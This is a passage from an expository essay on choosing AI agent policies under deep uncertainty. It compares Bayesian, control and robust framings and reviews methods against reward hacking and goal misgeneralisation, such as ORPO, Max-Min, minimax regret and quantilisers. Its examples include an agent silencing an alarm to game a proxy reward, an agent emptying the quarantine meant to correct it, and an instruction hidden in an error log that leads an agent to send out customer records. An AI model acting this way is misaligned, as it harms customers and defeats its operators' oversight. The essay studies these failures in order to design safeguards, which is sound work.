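Bayesians argue that people should always use probabilities, even if they have to guess them. Mogensen and Thorstad quote the philosopher John Broome, who accepts that the evidence on climate change does not determine every probability. His advice is still to keep to expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values".

One reason to agree is that choices imply something about probabilities anyway. If the developer accepts the payoffs in the table and prefers a limited release to a full one, it is acting as an expected-value maximiser would if *p* were above 3.6%. A Bayesian would say the developer should state a probability openly so that others can challenge it.

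Defenders of robustness reply that the best choice for one guess can be terrible if another reasonable guess is right. A full release is worth about 6 more than a limited one at *p* = 3%, but about 64 less at *p* = 10%. By choosing a full release, the developer would risk a large loss for a small gain, based on a probability that nobody can defend with confidence.

A Bayesian can include this doubt in the calculation. If the developer thinks there is an 80% chance that 3% is the right figure and a 20% chance that 10% is, the weighted average is 4.4%, which favours a limited release. This answers the reply if the developer can justify the 80% and the 20%. If it can't, it has the same problem choosing these probabilities as it had choosing between 3% and 10%.

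Treating all the states as equally likely doesn't avoid the difficulty, because the best option then depends on how people divide the states. With the three states in the table, limited release has the highest expected value, at 13.3. If the developer lists accidental and deliberate harm as separate states, the probability of harm rises from a third to a half. The expected value of limited release then falls to −2.5, and no release is best.

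The objection is strongest for a single decision-maker with good evidence, and Lempert and colleagues accept expected utility when the risks are well defined. But people in a group may agree on a choice without agreeing on a probability. Someone who puts *p* at 5% and someone who puts it at 40% can both support a limited release, so they gain nothing by negotiating a shared estimate first. Their disagreement with a colleague who puts it at 2% does matter, because that estimate leads to a different choice.

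### Does robust satisficing hide probabilities?

Robust satisficing prefers an option that is good enough in more of the possible cases, and Mogensen and Thorstad ask what "more" means. There are infinitely many values of *p* between 0 and 10%, so we need a way to measure parts of the range to say that an option is good enough in 66% of them. The earlier calculation gave equal weight to equal intervals, which looks like a uniform probability distribution over the possible values of *p*.

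The history of the rule supports this suspicion. Lempert has cited as inspiration Martin Starr's criterion, which explicitly gives every possible probability distribution equal probability and picks the option that is best under the largest share of them. In 1972, Rosenhead, Elton and Gupta noted that their own robustness measure was equivalent to assuming that all outcomes were equally likely and giving acceptable ones a utility of 1 and the rest 0.

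If the weights are probabilities, robust satisficing loses much of its justification. As Savage pointed out, anyone who assigns probabilities to different values of *p* can average them to get a single value. Weighting all values from 0 to 10% equally, for example, gives 5%. The developer would then have a precise probability and could maximise expected value.

Mogensen and Thorstad offer a possible reply. A probability distribution over several possibilities assumes that exactly one of them is true, but the evidence may be too incomplete to make any single value of *p* correct. In that case, the rational response is to hold an imprecise belief represented by the whole range. The weights measure how much of that range supports an option, not how likely any part of it is to contain the correct value.

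Mogensen and Thorstad admit that this reply does not fit everything RDM researchers say and do. Those researchers often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that correct ones exist to be found. They also usually count future scenarios, not probability distributions, and exactly one future will happen. Mogensen and Thorstad find the charge harder to rebut in that case.

The objection is weaker against RDM as a method than against robust satisficing as a rule. The finding that limited release fails when harm is both fairly likely and slow to notice does not depend on how anyone weights the scenarios. The developer can respond by adding an audit without estimating the fraction of futures in which it will prevent failure. If the audit were expensive, though, the developer would have to judge whether those failures were likely enough to justify the cost, which requires some view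 of the probabilities.

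## Training against the worst plausible objective

The developer deciding on a release compared a handful of options by hand. Researchers can also build a robust rule into training, so that the agent learns a policy that does acceptably well under every objective in an uncertainty set. The hard part is choosing the set. Any policy can do terribly under some objective if the set contains every imaginable one, and training is just ordinary optimisation if the set contains only the proxy reward.

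### Objectives that agree with the proxy on familiar behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from how designers pick a proxy reward. A traffic controller's designer might reward average speed because, among ordinary drivers, faster traffic goes with shorter journeys. They call a proxy *r*-correlated if it has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward across the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Elsewhere, the two rewards may differ by any amount. They define reward hacking as optimising such a proxy and getting a lower true reward than the reference policy achieves.

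Their remedy, ORPO (occupancy-regularised policy optimisation), subtracts a penalty for departing from the reference policy. RLHF already does this, using the KL divergence between the action choices of the trained policy and the reference policy. ORPO instead compares how often the two policies visit each state and action. For example, one odd command could leave the company's servers in a state the reference policy never reaches. A penalty on actions counts only the command, while ORPO also counts the time the servers spend in that state.

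ORPO uses the χ² divergence to measure how far the new policy departs from the reference policy. For each state and action, it divides the new policy's visit frequency by the reference policy's, subtracts 1 and squares the result. It then averages these squares, weighted by the reference policy's visit frequencies. This makes χ² very sensitive to rare events. If the reference policy takes an action once in 10,000 steps and the new policy takes it once in 100, the KL divergence is about 0.04 and χ² is about 1.

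### The worst reward that fits

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, use the same definition to build an uncertainty set of possible true rewards, which contains every function that has correlation *r* with the proxy under the reference policy. Their method, Max-Min, searches for the policy with the highest worst-case return over this set.

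Suppose we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. Every true reward in the set then has the form

*r* × proxy + √(1 − *r*²) × remainder

The remainder is anything with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 that is uncorrelated with the proxy. An imaginary adversary chooses it to be low wherever the new policy goes more often than the reference policy. The damage it can do depends on how far the new policy has moved, leaving out the part of the move that the proxy accounts for. If *g* is the new policy's average proxy reward, the guaranteed change in true reward is

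*r*·*g* − √(1 − *r*²)·√(χ² − *g*²)

With *g* = 1 and χ² = 2, the second square root is 1. The guaranteed change is 0.5 − 0.87 = −0.37 at *r* = 0.5 and 0.9 − 0.44 = +0.46 at *r* = 0.9. Staying with the reference policy guarantees a change of 0, so the agent should stay at *r* = 0.5 and move at *r* = 0.9. The better choice changes at about *r* = 0.71.

With the penalty strength its theory recommends, ORPO also favours a move over staying put exactly when *g* exceeds √(1 − *r*²)·√χ². The two methods can disagree about which of several good moves is best.

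### The silenced alarm again

In the earlier example with three answers, the proxy was wrong only about silencing the alarm, which it scored at 6 instead of −5. Its correlation with the true reward under the reference policy is still 0.75, because that policy rarely silences the alarm. A proxy can therefore correlate well with the true reward under the reference policy and still lead to disastrous behaviour.

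With only three answers, two rewards have the right mean, standard deviation and correlation. One is the true reward, and the other assigns about +15 to silencing the alarm. The policy with the best worst case repairs the fault 98.4% of the time and silences the alarm 1.6% of the time, and it scores 1.88 under either reward. With the KL penalty, no value of β raises the score under the true reward above about 1.35, because a penalty strong enough to discourage silencing also discourages repair.

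A quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits optimisation more simply. It ranks the reference policy's answers by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction and picks one of those at random. If the company keeps the top 10%, the agent repairs the fault 99% of the time and silences the alarm 1% of the time, for a true value of 1.93. If it kept only the top 0.1%, the agent would always silence the alarm. With the top 10%, no answer can become more than ten times as likely as under the reference policy, so the expected harm can't grow more than tenfold, however harm is defined. The company doesn't need to know *r* for this guarantee, but it must be able to tolerate ten times the reference policy's expected harm.

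### Five simulated tasks

Liu and colleagues compared Max-Min with ORPO on five tasks: merging self-driving cars into traffic, setting lockdown levels, giving insulin to a simulated patient, watering tomatoes, and training a small language model with RLHF. The worst-case figures are in standard deviations of the reward under the reference policy and exclude states that the researchers found the reference policy never visits.

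| Task | Flaw in the proxy | True reward: reference | ORPO | Max-Min | Worst case: ORPO | Max-Min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Speed replaces journey time | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | Omits political cost | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | Cost replaces health risk | −79,700 | −49,700 | −48,200 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Tomato | Bonus for standing at a sprinkler | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
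| RLHF | Small reward model replaces a large one | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

Max-Min, which trains for the worst case, has a better worst case than ORPO in every task. ORPO did better on the true reward in three of the five tasks, so Max-Min's caution lowered its true reward in those three. The comparison somewhat favours ORPO, because its settings came from results on the true reward, which designers wouldn't have. Liu and colleagues chose *r* for Max-Min using the worst case alone.

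Some of Max-Min's advantage comes from measuring departures from the reference policy more accurately. Both methods generally use a neural network to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each state than the reference policy does, and the original ORPO trained this network only briefly. When Liu and colleagues trained it fully, ORPO's worst case improved to −13,500 in Traffic and to −1.09 in Tomato, where it beat Max-Min.

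Two results fit the theory badly. First, keeping the reference policy guarantees 0, yet every worst case for Max-Min in the table is negative. In Traffic, Pandemic and Glucose, training started from the reference policy, so it made the guarantee worse. Second, a low *r* should keep the agent close to the reference policy, but at *r* = 0.1 the true reward in Glucose fell to −169,300, about twice as bad as the reference. Liu and colleagues tried nine values of *r* in each of four tasks, and Max-Min earned less true reward than the reference policy in 23 of the 36 cases. ORPO did so in 21, though Liu and colleagues consider the range of penalties too narrow for ORPO.

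They attribute the poor results at low *r* to excessive caution. But a policy that was merely too cautious would perform about as well as the reference policy, not far worse. It seems more likely that training failed to find the policies that are optimal under the formula, perhaps because the estimates of departure were poor. The theorem is sound, but an agent trained on this objective may not have the guarantee.

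### When the set leaves out the truth

The guarantee also fails if the true reward isn't in the set. Suppose the company in the alarm example assumes a correlation of 0.95 when the correct value is 0.75. The formula then gives a guaranteed gain of 0.23 for the policy that RLHF produced at β = 1, but that policy actually loses 0.34.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to choose *r*. They suggest, among other options, obtaining the true reward for a sample of the reference policy's behaviour and calculating a confidence interval. In the alarm example, a sample of 1,000 answers could easily contain no silenced alarms. The proxy and the true reward agree perfectly on the other two answers, so the estimated correlation would be 1. The penalty would vanish, and the agent would learn to silence the alarm every time. The company could guard against this by assuming a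 lower *r*, but it could not tell from the sample how much lower *r* should be.

A variant called Linear Max-Min assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, with no negative weights. This rules out far-fetched rewards and shows designers which features are most exposed. In Traffic, for example, the worst-case weights for the Max-Min policy fell almost entirely on the gap between vehicles. However, the known features may omit something people care about. With the proxy's features, Linear Max-Min guaranteed gains of 0.20 in Traffic and 0.65 in Pandemic. When Liu and colleagues used the true reward's features, some of which were missing in training, the guarantees fell to −0.12 and −0.17. The policies still did well on the true reward itself, and in Pandemic Linear Max-Min had the best result of any method.

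A correlation measured under the reference policy places no limit on rewards in states that policy never visits, so the adversary can make those rewards arbitrarily low. The theorem covers only policies that avoid such states. Avoiding them protects the company from new kinds of harm, but it also rules out any improvement that requires visiting a new state. For example, if the reference policy never moves a database to a faster machine, a perfectly robust agent won't either.

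Trained agents don't avoid these states completely. In Tomato, Max-Min spent about 1 step in 100,000 in them and ORPO about 1 in 4,000. If the worst possible reward there were −1 million, the worst case would be about −11 for Max-Min and −252 for ORPO. In Pandemic and Glucose, the network detected no unfamiliar states at all. Liu and colleagues think this may only mean that the network can't recognise them.

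### An adversary that chooses the situations

Robust training can also address goal misgeneralisation, where the reward is right but the agent learns the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese, which is usually in the top-left corner. The mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of to the cheese.

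Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of the training mazes, and a mouse that always goes to the corner loses 1 point in each of the others. Its average loss in training is 0.01. If training stops with an average loss within 0.02 of the best possible, it may produce this mouse. If the cheese is elsewhere in 90% of later mazes, the mouse loses 0.9 points on average.

Minimax-regret training adds an adversary that picks the mazes in which the mouse's regret, its shortfall from the best possible score, is largest. The adversary would move the cheese, giving the mouse a regret of 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within 0.02 of the minimax-regret optimum loses at most 0.02 on average under any mixture of the available mazes. In the dashboard example, the adversary would break the dashboard during training, and the company's two agents would no longer get the same score.

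Regret matters here because a maximin adversary could choose mazes with hardly any cheese, where any mouse would score badly and so learn little. In experiments with grid mazes, standard training produced goal misgeneralisation. Existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they didn't always find the minimax-regret policy.

The method needs a simulator that can produce the revealing situations, and a reward that is correct in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that rewards may be wrong in these rare situations. For example, if the company's score came from the dashboard, breaking the dashboard would not teach the agent anything about customers.

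### When every objective belongs to someone

Sometimes there are several real objectives because different people want different things. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) learns a reward for each group of people and trains the model to maximise the lowest expected reward across the groups, with the usual KL penalty. The idea comes from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, which favours the worst-off.

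Suppose 90% of users like brief answers and 10% like detailed ones. Brief answers score 10 with the first group and 2 with the second, detailed answers score 3 and 9, and a compromise scores 7 and 6. Brief answers have the highest average, at 9.2, but the max-min rule picks the compromise because its lowest score is the highest of the three. *MPO* (2025) explains that using this rule is like maximising a weighted average whose weights an adversary sets.

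The rule is easier to defend as fairness than as caution, since nobody has to ask which group's reward is the true one. But it requires comparable scores. Even a small group that rates everything between 0 and 1 would decide every choice if the other groups' scores were always higher. A group that the designers overlooked would also have no influence.

### Incomplete hypotheses and cautious bounds

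An agent can't hold a complete model of a world that contains the agent itself, so any list of complete models will usually omit the true one. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, uses hypotheses that describe only part of the world and so can be true without being complete. For example, a hypothesis might specify that the nightly backup always succeeds and leave everything else open. The agent represents what is left open as a set of probability distributions and plans for the worst of them, much as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. The theory also includes a way to update these sets without leading the agent to abandon its earlier plans. It describes ideal agents, so designers would still need a way to train a real one to follow it.

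Yoshua Bengio and another group of colleagues keep complete hypotheses but ignore those that the evidence has made implausible. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) considers a system that estimates whether an agent's proposed action would cause harm. It starts with a probability for each theory of the world and updates these as data arrive. The paper proves that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δ times its starting value. The chance of harm is therefore at most

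max over theories of (current probability × predicted chance of harm) / (δ × starting probability of the true theory)

Suppose the true theory had a prior probability of 20% and δ is 5%, so the denominator is 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. One theory now has a probability of 98% and predicts a 1 in 10,000 chance of harm. Another has a probability of 2% and predicts a 1 in 100 chance. Multiplying each theory's probability by its predicted chance of harm gives a larger product of 0.0002, and dividing that by 0.01 gives an upper bound of 2% on the chance of harm. If the second theory predicted a 50% chance of harm, the bound would be 100%, and a cautious system would block the action even though the average estimate of harm would be only about 1%.

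The company doesn't know which theory is true, so it has to assume a minimum for the true theory's starting probability. If the true theory wasn't on the list, its starting probability was zero and there is no bound.

### Admissibility Alignment

In *Admissibility Alignment*, Duffey (2026) proposes checking policies before they act instead of changing how they are trained. A simulator runs each candidate policy through many possible futures. The system rejects any policy that breaks a rule too often or whose worst outcomes are too bad on average, then picks the remaining policy with the highest expected utility. If none passes, it refers the decision to a person or does nothing. This is constrained optimisation, and it needs probabilities for both the futures and the values, so it doesn't avoid deep uncertainty.

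The only numerical results come from a toy simulation of two fixed policies. Conditions start normal and have a 2% chance of turning bad at each of 20 steps. The aggressive policy earns 1.2 per normal step, compared with 1.0 for the conservative one, but loses an extra 10 when conditions turn bad.

| Policy | Expected utility | Chance of breaking the rule | Average loss in the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
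| Aggressive | 8.75 | 7.8% | 47.4 |
| Conservative | 8.87 | 2.0% | 37.6 |

The check rejects the aggressive policy, but ordinary expected utility would have rejected it too. Duffey describes a case in which the two methods choose differently but gives no figures for it. Such cases are easy to construct. If the aggressive policy earned 1.21 per normal step, it would have the higher expected utility but break the rule just as often. The simulation illustrates a reasonable way to state limits on risk. It provides no evidence that anyone can build a good enough simulator for a real agent, and Duffey accepts that all the results depend on the simulator.

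### Less caution, or more information

One response to the drawbacks of caution is to discount doubtful rewards instead of assuming the worst about them. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reduces a reward's influence when the agent's value estimates disagree or when human ratings do. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking in tests with simulated raters. The method depends on larger errors coming with more disagreement. It would offer no protection if the same dashboard had misled all the raters, because they would agree.

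Liu and colleagues suggest applying minimax regret to *r* itself. The earlier move has a guaranteed change of −0.37 at *r* = 0.5 and +0.46 at *r* = 0.9. If the agent doesn't know which value is right and uses maximin, it stays, because staying can't lose anything. If it uses minimax regret, it moves, because the largest regret is 0.37 for moving and 0.46 for staying.

The agent could also ask an expert for the value of *r*. If asking reduced its reward by 0.1, its regret would be 0.1 whatever the answer, far less than it risks by staying or moving without asking. A maximin agent would still not ask, because in the worst case it would stay anyway and have 0.1 less reward. An agent that always assumes the worst may therefore be unwilling to give up reward for information that would make its caution unnecessary.

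When training can't produce the revealing situations, Abdel Sadek and colleagues see an option in work by Trinh and others on agents that detect unfamiliar situations and accept a penalty to consult an expert. Liu and colleagues add that their worst-case rewards could help designers choose which questions to ask people. In the alarm example, one question about silencing would remove most of the uncertainty. But the agent has to recognise that the question is worth asking, and the networks in these experiments often had trouble recognising unfamiliar states.

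## Where the three framings agree and where they part

The KL penalty in RLHF and the imaginary adversary in Max-Min training both keep a model close to its reference policy. Such overlaps are common because some of the differences between optimisation, control and robust decision-making are only differences in notation. The other differences affect what the company would have to know, test and prove before trusting an agent with its servers.

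### The same problem in different notation

Optimal control is optimisation over time. Take the agent whose excess boldness grew by 20% a week, and suppose the engineers' reports arrive without delay. Let each week cost the square of the deviation *x* plus the square of the correction *u*. The lowest possible total cost, *J*(*x*), satisfies

*J*(*x*) = min over *u* of {*x*² + *u*² + *J*(1.2*x* + *u*)}

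The best rule is to correct by 0.79 times the deviation each week. Random shocks with a mean of zero would not change it.

H-infinity control replaces the random shocks with an opponent, who adds *w* to the deviation each week and pays γ²*w*² for doing so:

*J*(*x*) = min over *u*, max over *w* of {*x*² + *u*² − γ²*w*² + *J*(1.2*x* + *u* + *w*)}

If γ² is very large, the opponent can do almost nothing and the best correction is still 0.79. At γ² = 3, the best correction rises to 1.09. If γ² is below about 2.44, no correction works, because the opponent can increase the loss without limit.

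The stronger correction protects only against what the opponent can do. When reports arrived a week late, the upper limit on corrections was 1.0, so the cautious rule would fail while the ordinary one would still work.

A penalty on the policy can also stand in for an adversary. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, prove a general result that takes this form for RLHF:

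max over π of {E[*r*(*y*)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)} = max over π, min over Δ of E[*r*(*y*) − Δ(*y*)]

Here Δ(*y*) is the amount by which the adversary lowers the reward for answer *y*. The adversary can choose any Δ for which exp(Δ(*y*)/β) averages at most 1 under the reference policy. A larger β allows more choices of Δ, so the trained policy is robust to more errors.

In the alarm example with β = 1, the adversary changes the rewards for repair, restarting and silencing the alarm from 2, 1 and 6 to 1.51 each. The agent then has no reason to change its mix of answers, and it is guaranteed at least 1.51 under every reward in the set. It got only 0.95 under the true reward, because the true reward is not in the set. Every reward in the set gives the reference policy an average at least as high as the proxy's 1.30, but the true reward gives it 1.29, and no value of β fixes this. The theorem helps explain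 why a KL penalty protects against some reward errors, but these may not be the errors the company has made.

In *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) apply the theorem to best-of-*n* sampling with a penalty. The guarantee covers a version that draws its answer at random from the optimal distribution, but does not directly cover the earlier deterministic version. They also tried a simpler penalty based on answer length, which performed as well as or better than the earlier methods. A penalty's success in experiments is therefore weak evidence that it works because of worst-case protection.

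### A worst case that is also an average

A similar identity connects robust choice to risk aversion. Let *P* be the company's best estimate of the probabilities and *U* the payoff. An adversary may replace *P* with any distribution *Q*, but pays θ for each unit of KL divergence. Then

min over *Q* of {E_Q[*U*] + θ·KL(*Q*‖*P*)} = −θ·log E_P[exp(−*U*/θ)]

The left side is a worst case over many distributions, while the right side needs only *P*. To prove that they are equal, write *Z* for E_P[exp(−*U*/θ)] and define a distribution *Q*\* by multiplying each outcome's probability under *P* by exp(−*U*/θ)/*Z*. Then for any *Q*,

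log(*Q*/*P*) = log(*Q*/*Q*\*) − *U*/θ − log *Z*

Averaging over *Q*, multiplying by θ and adding E_Q[*U*] makes the *U* terms cancel:

E_Q[*U*] + θ·KL(*Q*‖*P*) = θ·KL(*Q*‖*Q*\*) − θ·log *Z*

As in the proof for the optimal RLHF policy, the KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions match. The adversary therefore chooses *Q*\*, which leaves −θ·log *Z*. The sign is the reverse of the RLHF case because the adversary moves probability towards low payoffs instead of high rewards.

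Ranking options by the right side is the same as maximising expected utility under *P* with the utility function −exp(−*U*/θ), as Hansen and Sargent (2023) point out in *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*. Control engineers call this risk-sensitive control. *Equivalence Between Continuous-Time Risk-Sensitive Control and Rényi Divergence Minimization* (2026) gives the version for costs, with a parameter that works like 1/θ. According to the survey *Ergodic Risk-sensitive control* (2023), Jacobson first found that such problems lead to games between two opponents, and work by Glover and Doyle first connected them with robust control. For a broad class of control problems, an engineer can therefore get the same decision from a more risk-averse objective, beliefs slanted towards bad outcomes, or an imaginary opponent, as Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004) show in *Robust Control and Model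 Misspecification*.

Suppose the agent can take on a job worth 100 with probability 0.99 and −1,000 with probability 0.01. The job's expected value is 89. The table gives its robust value, which is the expected value under the adversary's distribution plus the penalty.

| θ | Adversary's probability of disaster | Expected value under it | Penalty | Robust value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 1% | 89 | 0 | 89 |
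| 1,000 | 2.9% | 68 | 13 | 80 |
| 300 | 28% | −212 | 215 | 3 |
| 100 | 99.8% | −998 | 459 | −540 |

If the alternative is to do nothing, which is worth 0, the company should accept the job when θ is above about 296 and refuse the same job when θ is lower.

For normally distributed payoffs, the robust value is the mean minus variance/(2θ). That formula is badly wrong for rare disasters. At θ = 100, it gives 29 for this job, while the actual robust value is −540.

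The robust value also depends on whether disasters happen together. Ten independent jobs of this kind have a robust value of about 802 at θ = 1,000. But if ten copies of the same agent share a flaw, so that all ten jobs succeed or fail together, the robust value is about −5,400. The expected value is 890 in both cases, so a company that looks only at expected values would miss the difference.

The identity also implies that if the true distribution is *Q* rather than the estimate *P*, the expected value is at least the robust value minus θ·KL(*Q*‖*P*). If the true chance of disaster is 5% and θ = 1,000, the company is guaranteed an expected value of at least 39, and the job's actual expected value is 45. *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Control of Quantum Systems* derives a similar bound and compares the KL term to the energy of a disturbance in H-infinity control.

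### What could justify a value of θ

Hansen and Sargent use θ to represent how worried the decision-maker is that the model is wrong. They suggest varying it and examining the worst-case distributions that result. They also allow separate parameters for doubt about which known model is right and doubt about whether any of them is. The company's engineers might have a lot of one kind of doubt and little of the other.

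Data can help rule out extreme values of θ. *A Quartet of Semigroups for Model Specification, Robustness, Prices of Risk* (Anderson, Hansen and Sargent, 2003) uses statistical detection theory to work out how much misspecification is worth worrying about. Suppose the agent has done the job 100 times, and that the 1% estimate and the worst case at θ = 1,000, a 2.9% chance of disaster, are equally likely to be true. The best test for telling them apart will be wrong about 23% of the time, so the company could reasonably worry about the 2.9% figure. At θ = 300 the worst case is a 28% chance of disaster. The test will almost never be wrong there, because a chance that high would almost certainly have shown up in the results.

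The job's value is positive at every θ above 296, so this seems to settle the matter in its favour, but only if the 100 jobs resembled live operation, which the engineers disagree about. Somebody also has to decide what error rate is acceptable in a test used to rule out a worst case.

The company's choice can also depend on whether the rule penalises the adversary for KL divergence or sets a cap on it. The cap gives a version of Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. At θ = 1,000, the adversary under the penalty uses a divergence of about 0.0126. If the company caps the divergence at that figure, the worst-case distribution is the same, but the job is worth only 68 because there is no penalty to add back. If the company were offered a certain 75 instead, it would take the job under the penalty and refuse it under the cap. *Dynamic Models with Robust Decision Makers* (2018) notes that the two kinds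 of preference are observationally equivalent yet can rank the same options differently.

People may also make the same choice for different reasons. QuantEcon's *Doubts or Variability?* reports a finding by Barillas and others that modest doubts about a model can have the same effect on choices and asset prices as strong aversion to risk. The distinction matters when the company decides what to do next, because better evidence can reduce its doubts about the agent but won't make a known 1% chance of disaster more acceptable to someone who dislikes risk.

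### The server decision in each framing

Suppose the company is deciding whether its agent may delete old files without an engineer's approval. Each unsupervised deletion saves 2 units of staff time, but deleting a file that somebody needs loses 5,000.

In the optimisation framing, the company needs to know how often the agent deletes the wrong file. The break-even rate is one mistake in 2,500 deletions. About 7,500 trial deletions without a mistake would give the company 95% confidence that the agent's error rate is lower than that, provided the trials are representative.

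A rare disaster adds to the average cost in proportion to its probability. If one deletion in 100 million destroyed the whole business, at a cost of 10 million, this would add only 0.1 to the average cost of a deletion. But the company would need about 300 million trials without a disaster to confirm that disasters were that rare.

In the control framing, the company asks how it would notice and undo a mistake. It could quarantine deleted files for 30 days. Storage costs 0.5 per file, and restoring a file costs 50. If people report 99% of wrongly deleted files in time, the average cost of a mistake falls from 5,000 to about 100, and the break-even rate rises to one mistake in 66 deletions. The company needs only about 200 trial deletions without a mistake.

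But it also needs evidence about the feedback. The engineers could deliberately quarantine 300 needed files, and if people reported all of them within 30 days, that would give 95% confidence in the 99% figure. They would also have to show that the agent can't empty the quarantine. The safe set consists of the states in which every recently deleted file can still be recovered, and the quarantine doesn't count as a safeguard if the agent can leave that set.

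In the robust framing, the company starts from the disagreement among its engineers. Some expect one mistake in 100,000 deletions, as in their model of the trials. Others expect one in 100 because live files are messier. A third group agrees with that higher rate and thinks the agent may also be able to empty the quarantine. The net gains per deletion are then:

- Immediate deletion gains 1.95 if the first group is right and loses 48 if either of the others is.
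- Quarantine gains 1.50 or 0.51 in the first two cases and loses 48.50 in the third.
- Approval by an engineer gains 0 in every case, assuming the engineer catches every mistake.

Both maximin and minimax regret favour quarantine if the company rules out the third group's view, and approval if it doesn't. The choice therefore depends on whether the agent can empty the quarantine, and the engineers can investigate that without agreeing on a mistake rate.

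A Bayesian could reach the same conclusion. Quarantine is better than approval only if the third group's view has a probability below about 3%, or below 1% if the second group is otherwise right. Checking the agent's permissions is probably easier than agreeing on whether the probability is above or below 3%. People using different framings can agree on all the numbers and still ask different questions first.

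| Question | Optimisation | Control | Robust choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the company know beforehand? | The loss, and the distribution of live tasks | How the system responds, how late reports are, and which states are safe | The plausible models, and how each option performs under them |
| What evidence would justify deployment? | Low average loss on representative tasks | Staged faults that people notice and reverse in time | Acceptable results under every model still in dispute |
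| How does a rare disaster count? | By its cost times its probability | As a breach to prevent, if it is outside the safe set | It may decide the choice, however unlikely it is |
| Does the company assume it can correct mistakes later? | Not necessarily | Yes | Only if the plan includes review points |
| Who must show what? | Testers: that the trials match live use | Engineers: that correction works and the agent can't disable it | Supporters of an option: that its bad cases are tolerable or impossible |

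These are only tendencies. An expected-loss calculation can include the quarantine, and a robust analysis can include feedback. But if nobody thinks to add them, either method may favour an arrangement that is needlessly cautious or dangerously hard to reverse.

### Conditions that favour each framing

Optimisation is the best starting point when the company can measure what it wants and undo mistakes. Moving jobs between servers to save electricity is an example. The company can measure power use and response times, the agent makes thousands of similar decisions, and an engineer can move a job back. A worst-case rule would sacrifice savings every day to avoid losses the company could easily absorb.

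Control works better when conditions keep changing but feedback is fast and reliable. A sudden rise in server load is hard to predict and easy to measure, so a controller can respond without knowing its cause. The feedback must be fast compared with the growth of the error, as the delayed reports on the agent's boldness showed. Even fast feedback doesn't help if engineers can't tell which way to correct. For example, a falling number of alarms might mean that the agent is repairing faults or that it is hiding them.

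The case for robust choice is strongest when harm would be irreversible and informed people disagree about the models. An example is deciding whether to let the agent delete the last copy of a database. The company can't let a few disasters happen to learn how often they occur, and no correction can bring the data back. Refusing permission does little harm if an engineer can approve the occasional deletion. Refusal would be harder to justify if the delay itself caused serious harm, because then no option would be safe.

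The company can use different framings for different actions. It could optimise job placement, put feedback limits on server load, and withhold the power to delete final copies until the dispute is settled. But harmless actions can combine into a harmful one. Restarting a server is normally reversible, but not if the agent has just moved the only copy of unsaved data into the server's memory. The company therefore has to classify sequences of actions, which is much harder than classifying single commands.

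### The possibility nobody listed

All three framings can fail when the company leaves out a possibility. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in an error log, and the agent responds by sending customer records to a stranger. If the test tasks contain no such instructions, the average loss doesn't include this outcome. If the controller measures only server load and missing files, its readings stay normal while the agent sends the records. If every model on the robust list assumes that error logs are harmless, the worst case on that list doesn't account for this attack.

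The adversary in the identity has the same limitation. Hansen and colleagues explain that requiring a finite KL divergence restricts which errors the adversary can consider. In particular, it can't give a positive probability to anything impossible under *P*, though it can make a listed disaster almost certain, as it did at θ = 100.

Suppose a leak of customer records is worth −1,000,000. If the company leaves the leak off its list of possible outcomes for the earlier job, the robust value at θ = 1,000 remains 80. If the company includes it with a probability of one in a million, the expected value falls only from 89 to about 88, but the robust value falls to about −986,000. The robust rule ignores any outcome given zero probability, but it can let an outcome with a tiny probability determine the decision. Adding every imaginable disaster to the list would therefore make the rule useless,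 so the company still has to judge which possibilities to take seriously.

Some precautions work without a complete list of what could go wrong. A backup that the agent can't reach protects the files from a bug, an attacker or a badly chosen reward, and nobody has to predict which of these will cause the loss. But it protects only against loss, and wouldn't stop the agent from sending the records to a stranger.

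## What each framing implies for research agendas

Unlike the company, which can buy a backup today, research funders have to choose among methods that don't exist yet, and the framing they adopt affects what they accept as progress. Under optimisation, progress is a better score on a measure of a stated failure. Under control, it is better measurement, faster correction or a proof that covers more of the system. Under robust choice, it is a method that still works if alignment turns out to be much harder than the method's inventors assumed.

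### Automated researchers and better scores

Once researchers can score a failure, AI agents can take over the search for improvements. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten failures, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy (agreeing with users at the expense of the truth). It had to improve small models, with about 2 to 7 billion parameters.

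For each failure, four agents surveyed the literature and five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They proposed training methods, tried each for about 30 minutes on one processor, and shared the results. They could not copy behaviour from a stronger model or train on benchmark data, and a monitor read their code to enforce this. On each of three to five benchmarks, a method's score was the share of the gap to perfection that it closed:

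(trained score − untrained score) / (1 − untrained score)

The agents maximised the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 5% of three gaps has an ordinary average of 55% but a geometric mean of 32%, so it scores lower than a method that closes 40% of each. The evaluator also rejected methods that made a model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

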